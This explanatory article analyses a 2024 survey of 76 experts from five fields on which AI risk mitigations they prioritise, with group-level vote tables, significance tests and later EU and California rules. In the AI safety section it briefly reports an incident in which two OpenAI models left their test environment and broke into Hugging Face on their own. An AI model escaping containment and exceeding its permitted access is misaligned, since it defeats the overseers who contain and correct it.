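# How experts from different fields rank AI risk mitigations, and why professional background shapes their priorities

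## The harms, the measures and the five kinds of specialist

An AI risk mitigation, or measure for short, is an action that an AI developer or a regulator takes to make a harm from AI less likely or less severe. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and protecting employees who report a danger. No developer can put equal effort into every possible measure, so regulators and companies often ask experts which ones matter most, and the answer depends partly on which experts they ask.

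In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts in five fields, namely AI safety, chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure such as power grids, elections and public debate, and discrimination. Each expert's task was roughly to choose ten measures from a list of 27. The experts also rated each measure against four kinds of harm. Which measures did specialists in each field choose, and why did their choices differ?

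### The four harms

The harms are drawn from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that places extra duties on providers of AI models with "systemic risk". In finance, that term usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The Act defines it differently in *Article 3*, which is available in the European Commission's online edition of the law. Under that definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind chatbots and AI agents. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale from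 the model to the products that other companies build on it.

In practice, the law treats a model as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless there is reason to think otherwise. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models above this threshold. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

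The Act's examples of systemic risk are in another explanatory paragraph, the European Commission's *Recital 110*. Uuk and colleagues reduced this long and rather untidy paragraph to four categories. The illustrations here are hypothetical.

- **Disruption of critical sectors.** Attackers use a model to find a flaw in the software of an electricity grid, and cut off a region's power.
- **Damage to democratic processes.** A campaign sends millions of voters messages that a model has tailored to each of them. No single message breaks a law, but together they change the result.
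- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks**, along with other serious risks to public health and safety. A model guides somebody with no laboratory training through the making of a pathogen.
- **Harmful bias and discrimination.** Thousands of employers screen job applicants with products built on one model, and the model scores one ethnic group lower than the rest.

Bias fits the legal definition least well, because much weaker models discriminate too. It is systemic mostly because of its reach, since one model's flaw appears in every product that contains the model.

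A bigger difficulty is that *Recital 110* also covers models that slip out of human control or copy themselves, and these risks do not clearly fit any of the four categories. The EU's later *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) requires developers that sign up to always assess CBRN risks, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It treats democratic processes as something manipulation could undermine. Non-discrimination has no separate heading and is only one of many examples for developers to draw on when they look for further risks. The 2024 ratings therefore only partly match the risks that developers now have to examine first.

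The choice of measures also has legal weight. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to order developers of general-purpose models to adopt risk-mitigation measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

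### The 27 measures

There is no agreed way to sort measures like these. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 of them from 13 documents, including the 2024 survey, and sorts them into four categories with 23 subcategories. The researchers first tried grouping the measures by stage of development, by who carries them out and by the risk they address. Sixteen measures did not fit any of the final categories. For comparing specialists, it is probably enough to sort measures more simply, by who acts and on what.

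| Family | Measures on the list | What one of them involves |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before training or release | Pre-development risk assessments; pre-deployment risk assessments; intolerable risk thresholds | Before training a model, the company forecasts what it will be able to do and decides how to proceed |
| Outside scrutiny | Third-party audits before deployment; external assessment of testing procedures; vetted researcher access; advanced access for vetted researchers; bug bounties | Independent auditors get technical access to a model and judge its safety before release |
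| Limits on the model or its users | Staged deployment; fine-tuning restrictions; capability restrictions; know-your-customer screening; bans on high-stakes applications; input and output filtering | The company checks who its customers are before it gives them a model with high potential for misuse |
| Changes to the model itself | Data curation; harmlessness training; adversarial robustness; unlearning | Engineers try to remove one ability, such as pathogen design, from a finished model |
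| Company governance | Risk-focused governance structures; whistleblower protections; spending on safety relative to capabilities; safety drills; advanced information security | The board has a risk committee, and internal auditors report directly to the board |
| Reporting to government | Incident reports and security information sharing; safety cases; transparent governance structures; pre-registration of large training runs | The company tells selected governments about accidents and near misses |

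Some of these placements are debatable. An intolerable risk threshold, for example, could equally go under outside scrutiny or limits, because an outside body sets the threshold and the company must be ready to halt development immediately if a model crosses it. Incident reports may also go to other companies.

The published table also seems to contain a slip in its description of safety cases. A safety case is normally a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, but Uuk and colleagues give it the same description as transparent governance, which is telling a regulator how the company makes its high-stakes decisions. Several respondents worried that companies would abuse an exception for "proprietary information" in the safety-case measure. The printed description has no such exception, so these respondents had probably read a different text.

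More importantly, every measure on the list is a job for the company that provides the model. The list includes nothing that an election authority, a grid operator or a public health agency could do itself. The additions that respondents suggested went well beyond the company and included citizen panels, liability for damages and a publicly funded safety institute.

The list also doesn't show which measure is for which harm. This is a common omission. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that many of its 831 measures came with no statement of the risk they were meant to address, although a company worried about misinformation probably needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities. Specialists therefore have to match measures to harms themselves, and they do so with the failures of their own field in mind.

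### The five fields

Uuk and colleagues give affiliations for 57 of their 76 respondents but do not show which expert group each belonged to, so matching employers to fields takes some guesswork.

**AI safety** specialists study the models themselves: whether a model does what its developer intended, how to test it, and how its safeguards break. They consider it a failure when a model acts against its instructions or escapes human control, even if nobody gets hurt. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes a recent example. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own. An infrastructure specialist would want to know whether any essential service had stopped, and a researcher on bias might find little in the case relevant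 to their work. AI safety researchers tend to work in university computer science departments, in small institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, and inside AI companies. Only one of the 57 respondents listed a developer of large models, Google DeepMind, as an affiliation.

**CBRN** specialists study how people obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and what usually stops them, such as scarce materials or a lack of laboratory skill. They ask whether an AI model removes one of those obstacles. Because a single successful attack can be a catastrophe, they think much more about a model's most dangerous user than its typical one. They work in government, in biosecurity groups such as SecureBio and in arms-control institutes such as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Both organisations are among the 57 affiliations.

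People in **critical infrastructure** try to keep electricity, water, hospitals and payments running. For them, failure means an outage, especially one that spreads to other services, as when a power cut stops the water pumps. Many work for the operators of these services, for security firms or for public agencies. No utility, hospital or bank appears among the 57 affiliations. Some of the 19 unnamed respondents may have worked for one, but the sample seems to include few people who run such systems day to day.

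Specialists in **democratic processes** study how citizens learn about politics, argue, vote and come to trust or distrust institutions. The failures they worry about are often slow and have no clear victim. Uuk and colleagues, in their taxonomy, cite research in which fake online content made with AI lowers general trust without directly harming any one person. It is hard to tell when such a harm happened or which model caused it. These specialists work in universities and in civic and research groups, and respondents came from several such organizations, including Demos, Build Up and the Stanford Internet Observatory.

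Researchers on **discrimination and bias** ask whether a system treats some groups worse than others. A system can produce unfair outcomes in ordinary use, even when it works as designed and no one is attacking it. Many of these researchers have posts in computer science, law or philosophy, and others work for watchdogs such as AlgorithmWatch, which is on the list of affiliations. Their idea of failure has legal standing, because the definition of a "serious incident" in *Article 3* includes a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

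AI safety specialists study a technology, while the other four groups study a harm. Someone who has spent a career on biological weapons or election interference has seen the harm arise without AI and knows remedies that don't involve AI companies, but may have only a rough idea of how well a filter or an unlearning technique works. An AI safety researcher is likely to know more about the techniques and less about the harms and their other remedies. Since the four harms in the 2024 survey did not include loss of control, its AI safety specialists were rating measures against harms studied mainly by people in other fields.

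Uuk and colleagues put each respondent in one group, although the specialties can overlap in a single career. A researcher at RAND, where several respondents worked, might study both the theft of AI models and the weapons that a thief could build with them.

### Severity, likelihood, tractability and priority

When two specialists disagree about a measure, they may be answering different questions. These include how bad a harm would be if it happened (severity), how likely it is to happen (likelihood), and how far the available measures could reduce it (tractability). Whether a measure should come before others (priority) depends on all three, as well as on what it costs and what is already in place.

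The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. In an invented example, harm A would do 1,000,000 units of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, so its expected damage is 1,000 units. Harm B would do 2,000 units and has a 90 percent chance, so its expected damage is 1,800 units. B is the larger risk, although A is 500 times as severe.

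Now suppose the available measures could halve the chance of A but lower the chance of B by only a tenth. They would remove 500 units of expected damage from A and 180 from B. Although A is the smaller risk, it is more tractable, so effort spent on it does more good. The priority of any one measure also depends on what is already in place. Screening customers might account for most of the reduction in A, yet add almost nothing at a company whose filters already block the same people.

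Multiplying probability by severity is itself open to dispute. Someone who thinks irreversible disasters deserve extra weight would rank A first from the start, and no further data about either harm would prove them wrong. An estimate of risk also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. CSET explains that developers following the EU's code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and compare the result with limits that they themselves set in advance.

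The 2024 survey was mostly about tractability. For each harm, Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would effectively reduce the risk, and told respondents to assume that the law required it, the company carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions remove much of what makes a measure hard to adopt. Uuk and colleagues warn that a high rating does not necessarily mean respondents want the measure adopted.

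Choosing ten of the 27 measures is closer to judging priority, though respondents chose without regard to cost. They were not asked how severe or how likely they thought each harm was. A CBRN specialist and a researcher on bias could therefore agree on every rating and still choose different measures, because each gives more weight to a different harm. Two specialists who weigh the harms identically could also choose differently if one trusts filters and the other has seen people get round them. Either cause could produce the same lists of ten, so explaining the choices requires the separate ratings for each harm and the respondents' written reasons.

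## How the 2024 survey was run and what it found overall

### Choosing the 27 measures

Uuk and colleagues began by reviewing academic papers, company reports and policy documents, using their own judgement about what to include instead of a fixed search procedure. This gave them a starting list of 110 measures. The first 50 repeat the statements in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. That survey had a different purpose and was about companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.

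To shorten the list, Uuk and colleagues asked, among other things, whether each measure had a plausible link to systemic risk, whether experts had recommended it for similar risks, and whether some companies already used it. These criteria favour familiar measures. Every measure also had to look promising to get onto the list, so it isn't very surprising that respondents thought most of them would work.

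In June 2024, 15 people at a workshop at an AI safety conference rated a draft list of 37 measures. Uuk and colleagues used the ratings to refine the list, and the final version had 27. An AI safety conference probably attracts few election researchers or hospital engineers, so AI safety had more influence than the other four fields over which measures respondents could choose. How much this changed the results is unclear. Incident reporting, for example, is not specific to AI safety, and many respondents compared it to the system used in aviation. The larger effect may have been on which measures were left off the list.

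### Who answered

The researchers invited 303 experts, whom they found through influential papers, recommendations from colleagues and their own professional networks. The survey ran in August, when many people are on holiday, and 76 experts (25%) completed it. Another 29 started but didn't finish, and the researchers discarded their answers. The survey's length may explain some of these dropouts, because rating 27 measures against four harms takes 108 separate judgements, not counting any written comments.

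The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many people in each field received an invitation.

| Field | Invited | Completed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 108 | 29 | 27% |
| Critical infrastructure | 37 | 8 | 22% |
| Democratic processes | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| CBRN | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Discrimination and bias | 51 | 14 | 27% |

Response rates were fairly similar across fields, so the imbalance between fields mostly comes from the invitations. AI safety specialists made up more than a third of the people invited and 38% of those who answered, so the overall totals lean towards their choices. Critical infrastructure had only eight respondents, so one person changing their answer would move that group's result by more than 12 percentage points.

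Response rates differed more between types of employer. About 52 of the people invited worked in industry, and only six of them (12%) completed the survey, compared with 27% of academics and 29% of people at non-profits. Industry therefore made up 7.9% of the final sample. This is a weakness because company staff are likely to know which measures would be slow, expensive or easy to fake. Uuk and colleagues suggest that academics and non-profit staff may also worry more about AI than people in industry do, but six industry respondents are too few to check this.

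Of the respondents, 92% had published on the subject, and 25% were at senior level, 57% mid-level and 18% junior. The paper correctly describes most respondents as having relevant publications, but it also describes most as holding senior positions, which these figures contradict.

### What the experts had to do

Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce a given harm, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". They could also mark a measure "not feasible" if they thought the science behind it was too immature for companies to use it robustly. Finally, they picked the ten measures they thought would reduce systemic risk most effectively in combination.

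Respondents also wrote about 120 pages of optional comments explaining their answers. The researchers read these and used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help find patterns and shorten summaries. They checked its work but warn that some mistakes may remain. Some respondents wanted more detailed scenarios, such as a government using AI to develop a new pathogen. Without such detail, two people rating the same measure against "CBRN risks" may have had quite different attackers in mind.

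Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the law already demanded each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator was checking. This stops them from marking down a good idea just because they expect politicians to reject it. But it also means their answers don't account for companies that comply only on paper, auditors who lack the skill or independence to find problems, or understaffed regulators.

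These omissions matter. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Perhaps that is enough, but the survey told respondents not to worry about whether staffing was adequate. Incident reporting has had difficulties too. Gao reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

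Assuming good execution probably helps some measures more than others. Several respondents pointed out that a company assessing the risks of its own product has a financial reason to find them acceptable. The assumption removes that problem, but it makes less difference to information security, since a company already wants to stop thieves from taking its model. Without the assumption, both the order of the measures and their overall ratings might change.

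### The overall ranking

Third-party audits before deployment came first, appearing in 64% of the top-ten selections, ahead of incident reporting (55%), whistleblower protections (54%) and pre-deployment risk assessments (53%). Unlearning came last with 9%.

Respondents liked audits because outsiders may notice risks that a company misses or prefers to ignore, but they noted that auditors have no standard methods yet. They valued incident reports that include near misses, though one worried that regulators would get more information than they could handle. Respondents thought unlearning was too new, and some doubted that it would remove abilities permanently.

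If all 76 experts had picked ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the selections, or 28 of them. By a rough calculation, chance alone would put most measures between 20 and 36 selections. Only five measures are above that range: the top four and, by a small margin, risk-focused governance structures. Five are below it: fine-tuning restrictions, pre-registration of large training runs, harmlessness training, safety drills and unlearning. The totals for the other 17 are hard to distinguish from the results of random selection. Some of these measures may still have strong support in one field and little in another, which the total would hide.

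Incident reporting appeared in 42 selections, whistleblower protections in 41 and risk assessments in 40, so their exact order means little. Audits have a clearer lead, with 49.

Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures, based on how often experts selected each one and how many agreed that it would work. The last column of the table below gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four harms, counting both "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree".

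| Recommended measure | Share of top-ten selections | Agreement that it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before deployment | 64% | 62–87% |
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 55% | 70–91% |
| Whistleblower protections | 54% | 66–75% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 53% | 70–86% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 49% | 59–79% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 45% | 51–78% |
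| External assessment of testing procedures | 45% | 63–83% |
| Input and output filtering | 42% | 51–84% |

All eight recommended measures appeared in more than 40% of selections and had majority agreement for every harm, but two measures that Uuk and colleagues left out also meet both conditions. Staged deployment and spending on safety relative to capabilities each appeared in 41% of selections, one respondent fewer than filtering. Agreement on safety spending ranged from 62% to 79%, so its lowest rating was well above the lowest for filtering or risk thresholds. The paper's stated criteria do not explain why these two were omitted. It seems best to treat the first four or five recommendations as the survey's finding and the rest as the authors' reasonable choice among measures with similar support.

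Bans on high-stakes applications appeared in 46% of selections, more often than three of the recommended measures, yet in the other task fewer than half the respondents thought they would work against harms to democracy or against bias. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts may see such bans as more effective alongside other measures, but also that differences like this may just reflect inconsistent answers to a complicated survey. Some respondents may also have chosen the bans with a single harm in mind.

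### Does everyone think the measures are feasible?

According to the paper, at least 91% of experts thought each measure was technically feasible. This figure is much weaker than it sounds because it counts everyone who did not tick "not feasible", including experts who answered "I don't know" or strongly disagreed that the measure would work.

Only 8% of respondents marked unlearning as not feasible, but the other 92% did not all believe in it. Between 25% and 30% of respondents, depending on the harm, said they did not know whether it would work. Advanced information security has a feasibility score of 100%, although more than a fifth of respondents answered "I don't know" for every harm.

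The researchers probably calculated the percentages from the pooled answers for all four harms, rather than from the number of experts. Even one expert out of 76 would be 1.3%, but the paper gives a figure of 0.7% for two measures. If the answers were pooled, an expert who considered a measure infeasible only against bias would add a quarter as much to the percentage as one who considered it infeasible against all four harms.

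The survey's tasks also conflicted somewhat. A respondent who thought nobody yet knew how to do unlearning properly had to choose between assuming good execution, as instructed, and marking it infeasible. Only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility, and their comments were noticeably more doubtful than the headline figure. Several thought, for instance, that nobody could yet reliably forecast a model's risks before training it.

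Safety cases' rank (30% of selections) probably shouldn't carry much weight either, because of the duplicate description in the published table.

### The authors' own position

Three of the paper's six authors, including the first two, work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to influence AI policy. The lead author, Risto Uuk, helped shape the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk, according to his staff profile at the institute. The survey took its four harms from that part of the law.

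This doesn't make the votes wrong. The authors did not cast them, and they published the survey questions, summaries of the comments and many respondents' names. But their judgement affected which measures they listed, whom they invited and which eight measures they recommended. The institute's name could also have influenced who replied, because people who think such organisations exaggerate the dangers of AI might well ignore a long survey from one. A team with different commitments could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same questions to a new sample, preferably with many more people from industry and critical infrastructure.

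### What has become law or practice since

The four most-selected measures have all made some progress since 2024, though audits have had the hardest time in law.

The EU's Code of Practice covers all four in some form. It is voluntary, as CSET explains, but following it helps a company comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the code, a company must submit a report before releasing a model on the model's risks, the company's mitigations and any external evaluations. It must also track and document serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes.

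*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires a company to use independent evaluators unless its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The survey's respondents did not have to consider whether companies could appoint qualified evaluators, because they assumed that every audit was well executed.

The code does not independently confirm the survey, because some of the same people were involved in both. The vice-chairs listed in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) include Marta Ziosi, who took part in the survey, and Markus Anderljung, who reviewed the survey paper. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the survey paper, also became involved in work on the code, although the paper describes the two projects as unrelated. Several of the measures were also already popular.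 In 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would arrange external testing and share information about safety risks.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned some of these measures into legal duties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers of the most advanced models: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the California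 Legislature's summary. Other companies may therefore learn less from them than the survey's "information sharing" suggests, although the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

SB 53 also extends whistleblower protections. California's general whistleblower law covers employees but not contractors, and only employees who report a breach of the law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these limits matter for AI because companies often use contractors to test safety, and a new danger may not involve a breach of any law.

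SB 53's main duties don't include the measure that ranked first in the survey, which was to have outsiders assess a model's safety before release. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits, but only from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Those audits would have been less demanding than the survey's measure, because they would only have checked whether a company was following its own safety protocols.

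Outside scrutiny has gone further where companies have agreed to it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models, and it arranged tests of GPT-5 in areas such as deception and cyberattacks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report afterwards. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees' access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four outside organisations. The assessors can publish their findings, but both companies can remove some confidential material first, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay.

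## Which measures each group chose

Besides the totals for all 76 respondents, Uuk and colleagues published a bar chart that splits the votes for each measure by expert group. They did not calculate what percentage of each group chose each measure.

### Working out the group figures

The label on each bar segment gives one group's votes as a share of all 76 respondents. For third-party audits, the AI safety segment is labelled 29%, which is 22 of the 76. The survey had 29 AI safety specialists, so 22 of 29, or 76%, chose audits. All the group percentages below were calculated this way from the published chart, and the statistical tests were also calculated from it.

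The percentages can be converted to numbers of people without rounding error, because one person is 1.3% of the sample and each whole-number label therefore matches only one possible number of people. Respondents had to choose ten measures each, and the totals match this in every group but one. The eight infrastructure specialists cast exactly 80 votes, for example, and the 13 democracy specialists cast 130. The AI safety group cast 288 votes instead of 290, perhaps because one or two people chose fewer than ten measures.

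Among bias specialists, 64% chose bans on high-stakes applications, compared with 52% of AI safety specialists. The chart is easy to misread as showing the opposite, because it labels the AI safety segment 20% and the bias segment 12%. Uuk and colleagues warn in the caption that these labels are not percentages of each group.

The table shows the 17 measures that say most about the groups, with the number of people in each group in brackets.

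| Measure | AI safety (29) | Critical infrastructure (8) | Democratic processes (13) | CBRN (12) | Bias (14) | All (76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 76% | 75% | 46% | 58% | 57% | 64% |
| Incident reports | 69% | 63% | 23% | 42% | 64% | 55% |
| Whistleblower protections | 52% | 38% | 69% | 50% | 57% | 54% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 52% | 50% | 77% | 42% | 43% | 53% |
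| Risk-focused governance structures | 52% | 50% | 54% | 50% | 36% | 49% |
| Bans on high-stakes applications | 52% | 25% | 46% | 25% | 64% | 46% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 55% | 38% | 8% | 58% | 50% | 45% |
| External assessment of testing | 41% | 25% | 62% | 33% | 57% | 45% |
| Input and output filtering | 38% | 50% | 31% | 58% | 43% | 42% |
| Advanced information security | 52% | 88% | 15% | 42% | 14% | 41% |
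| Staged deployment | 59% | 38% | 31% | 33% | 21% | 41% |
| Capability restrictions | 52% | 38% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 41% |
| Advanced access for researchers | 34% | 25% | 54% | 17% | 64% | 39% |
| Vetted researcher access | 21% | 0% | 54% | 50% | 57% | 36% |
| Pre-development risk assessments | 7% | 63% | 38% | 58% | 50% | 34% |
| Transparent governance structures | 21% | 38% | 38% | 17% | 57% | 32% |
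| Know-your-customer screening | 38% | 25% | 31% | 33% | 7% | 29% |

Random choice would give every cell about 37%. The percentages are less precise than they look, because one vote changes a percentage by 7 or 8 points even in the democracy, CBRN and bias columns.

### The five groups

The **AI safety** specialists have a clear top ten. Audits (22 votes) and incident reports (20) lead, followed by staged deployment (17), risk thresholds (16) and six measures with 15 each, while the next measure has only 12.

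AI safety experts stood out for favoring limits on AI models. More than half of them chose each of staged deployment, risk thresholds, capability restrictions and bans on high-stakes applications. No other group had majority support for more than one of these four measures. Some respondents told Uuk and colleagues that they preferred measures that slow the introduction of powerful AI capabilities to society. That would fit the AI safety experts' choices, but the paper doesn't say which field these respondents came from.

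AI safety specialists were much less interested in changing the model itself. Nine of the 29 chose adversarial robustness (training a model to resist attempts to trick it), five chose data curation, five chose harmlessness training and two chose unlearning. All four counts are lower than would be expected from random choice. This is a little surprising, because these specialists probably know the techniques best.

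Only two of them chose pre-development risk assessments, while 15 chose risk assessments before deployment, when there is a finished model to test. Among infrastructure, CBRN and bias specialists, the earlier assessment was slightly more popular than the later one.

Seven of the eight **critical infrastructure** specialists chose advanced information security, the highest support any group gave any measure. It protects the AI company's own systems, especially the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), but wouldn't directly make a power grid harder to attack. Some respondents compared their choices to good information security practice, which aims to limit the damage from an attack, and an infrastructure specialist might well think this way.

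Audits came second in this group with six votes, then incident reports and pre-development assessments with five each. Nobody chose vetted researcher access or safety drills. Chance could explain the lack of votes for drills, which seems odd for a field that has to plan for emergencies. Only 12 of the survey's 76 respondents chose drills, and if those votes had fallen at random, there would be a 23% chance that none came from this group.

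The 13 specialists in **democratic processes** preferred measures that let people find out what a company is doing. Ten chose pre-deployment risk assessments and nine chose whistleblower protections, so at least six of them chose both. Eight chose external assessment of testing. Seven chose each of the two kinds of researcher access, and seven chose risk-focused governance structures.

Only one of the democracy specialists chose intolerable risk thresholds, although about half of the other respondents did. Only three chose incident reports, which is hard to reconcile with their support for whistleblowers, because both measures reveal problems inside a company. However, a company writes its own incident reports, whereas a whistleblower can reveal what the company would rather hide. We can only guess whether the democracy specialists had this difference in mind.

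**CBRN** specialists had no clear favourite. Audits, risk thresholds, filtering and pre-development assessments each received seven votes from the 12 specialists. Four more measures received six, including data curation, which might keep dangerous biological or chemical information out of a model's training data. Every measure received between two and seven votes, about the spread that 12 people choosing at random would produce. The specialists may still have chosen carefully, but either they shared few priorities or the group was too small to reveal them, so a ranking of "what CBRN experts want" from this survey would be of very little use.

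But they treated the two kinds of researcher access differently. Six chose vetted access, which gives researchers an ordinary connection to a model and legal protection while they test it. Only two chose advanced access, which can include inspecting and modifying the model's internals. People who worry about the most dangerous user may not want to give out tools for changing a model, but a gap of four votes is weak evidence for that.

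The **discrimination and bias** specialists agreed with one another much more than the CBRN specialists did. Incident reports, bans on high-stakes applications and advanced access for researchers each got votes from nine of the 14 specialists. Audits, whistleblower protections, external assessment of testing, vetted researcher access and transparent governance each got eight votes. All of these except the bans would help people outside a company learn what it is doing. Only two specialists chose information security, and only one chose customer screening.

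The description of the bans on certain uses includes a requirement for know-your-customer procedures, so respondents who chose the bans had little reason to vote for customer screening as well. Only 41% of all respondents agreed that the bans would reduce harmful bias, yet specialists in bias chose them more often than any other group did. These specialists may know something about the bans that other respondents don't, or they may have been thinking of other harms when they picked their ten measures.

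### Is there a consensus across the groups?

Uuk and colleagues write that audits, incident reports and pre-deployment risk assessments "showed particularly strong consensus across different expert groups". Their evidence is totals for the whole sample, which can be high even when one group is unconvinced.

A fairer test would be whether at least 40% of every group chose the measure. Audits pass, with a low of 46% among democracy specialists. Pre-deployment assessments pass narrowly, with lows of 42% in the CBRN group and 43% in the bias group. No other measure on the list of 27 passes. Whistleblower protections would have passed with one more vote from the infrastructure group, and risk-focused governance structures with one more from the bias group.

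Only 23% of democracy specialists put incident reports in their top ten, the same share as chose safety drills and harmlessness training. This clearly contradicts the paper's claim that incident reporting is one of the most highly regarded measures "across all expert groups". Yet the sample as a whole rated incident reports the most effective of all 27 measures against damage to democratic processes, with 72% agreeing that they would work.

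Only three of the 13 specialists chose incident reports, but support among such specialists in general could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 54%. Some of those who didn't choose the reports may also have thought they would work but preferred ten other measures. The vote therefore doesn't prove that these specialists think little of incident reports. The results seem to justify only the conclusion that audits and pre-deployment assessments had reasonable support in all five fields, and that incident reports had strong support in three.

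Risk-focused governance structures are arguably the real consensus choice: between 50% and 54% of respondents in four groups chose them, as did 36% in the fifth. Uuk and colleagues instead stress that respondents trusted a company's internal processes less without independent oversight. The two findings are compatible, since about half the respondents in most fields can choose a measure that is nobody's favourite.

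### Which differences could be chance?

Groups this small will differ by chance even if their fields have identical views. Two of the 29 AI safety specialists chose pre-development assessments, compared with 24 of the other 47 respondents. If those 26 votes were distributed at random among all 76 respondents, a split at least this unlikely would occur about once in 20,000 times (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.00005).

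That figure needs correcting for the number of comparisons. With 27 measures and five groups, there are 135 ways to compare one group with everybody else, so at least one result with odds of 1 in 100 is likely to appear by luck. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply each p-value by the number of comparisons. For pre-development assessments this gives about 0.007, still well below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the difference is very probably real, at least among the kinds of people who answered this survey.

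None of the other differences passes. The two that look most dramatic are these:

- One of 13 democracy specialists chose risk thresholds, against 33 of the other 63 respondents. The p-value is about 0.003 before correction and about 0.4 after it.
- Seven of eight infrastructure specialists chose information security, against 24 of the other 68. The p-value is about 0.007 before correction and about 0.9 after it.

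Both p-values are one-sided, meaning they count only surprising results in the direction observed. This makes the differences look slightly stronger than a two-sided test would, but they still aren't statistically significant after correction. The low vote for incident reports among democracy specialists is even weaker evidence of a difference, with a p-value of about 0.01 before correction.

These failures are due more to the small size of the groups than to the experts' priorities. Seven of the eight infrastructure specialists chose information security, but even if all eight had, the corrected p-value would have been about 0.08, too high to pass the test. The survey can therefore suggest that infrastructure specialists care unusually strongly about information security, but it had no realistic chance of establishing it.

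Combining groups can make differences a little easier to detect. Four of the 27 democracy and bias specialists chose information security, compared with 27 of the 49 specialists in the other three fields. A plausible explanation is that AI safety, infrastructure and CBRN specialists all tend to think about attackers. The uncorrected one-sided p-value is about 0.0005, but this grouping was chosen after looking at the results. Five groups can be divided in two in 15 ways, which makes 405 comparisons across the 27 measures, and correcting for all of them raises the p-value to about 0.2. The result for pre-development assessments remains significant after this stricter correction, with a p-value of about 0.02.

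Across all 27 measures, the variation between groups is about 30% greater than one would expect if the same 76 people had been divided into groups at random. This suggests that the fields differ on more than pre-development assessments, but it doesn't show which other measures they differ on. How unusual the 30% is depends on which measures the same people tended to choose together, and the published totals don't include that information.

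### How alike are the groups?

The correlation between two groups' votes shows roughly how similar their choices were across all 27 measures. It is 1 if the votes rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

| | Critical infrastructure | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| **Critical infrastructure** | | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
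| **Democratic processes** | | | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| **CBRN** | | | | 0.37 |

Democracy and bias specialists made the most similar choices (0.56), followed by AI safety and infrastructure specialists (0.53). Infrastructure and democracy specialists had almost nothing in common (0.04). All ten figures are positive, so no two fields made opposite choices. The figures are positive partly because every group avoided the same few measures, such as unlearning.

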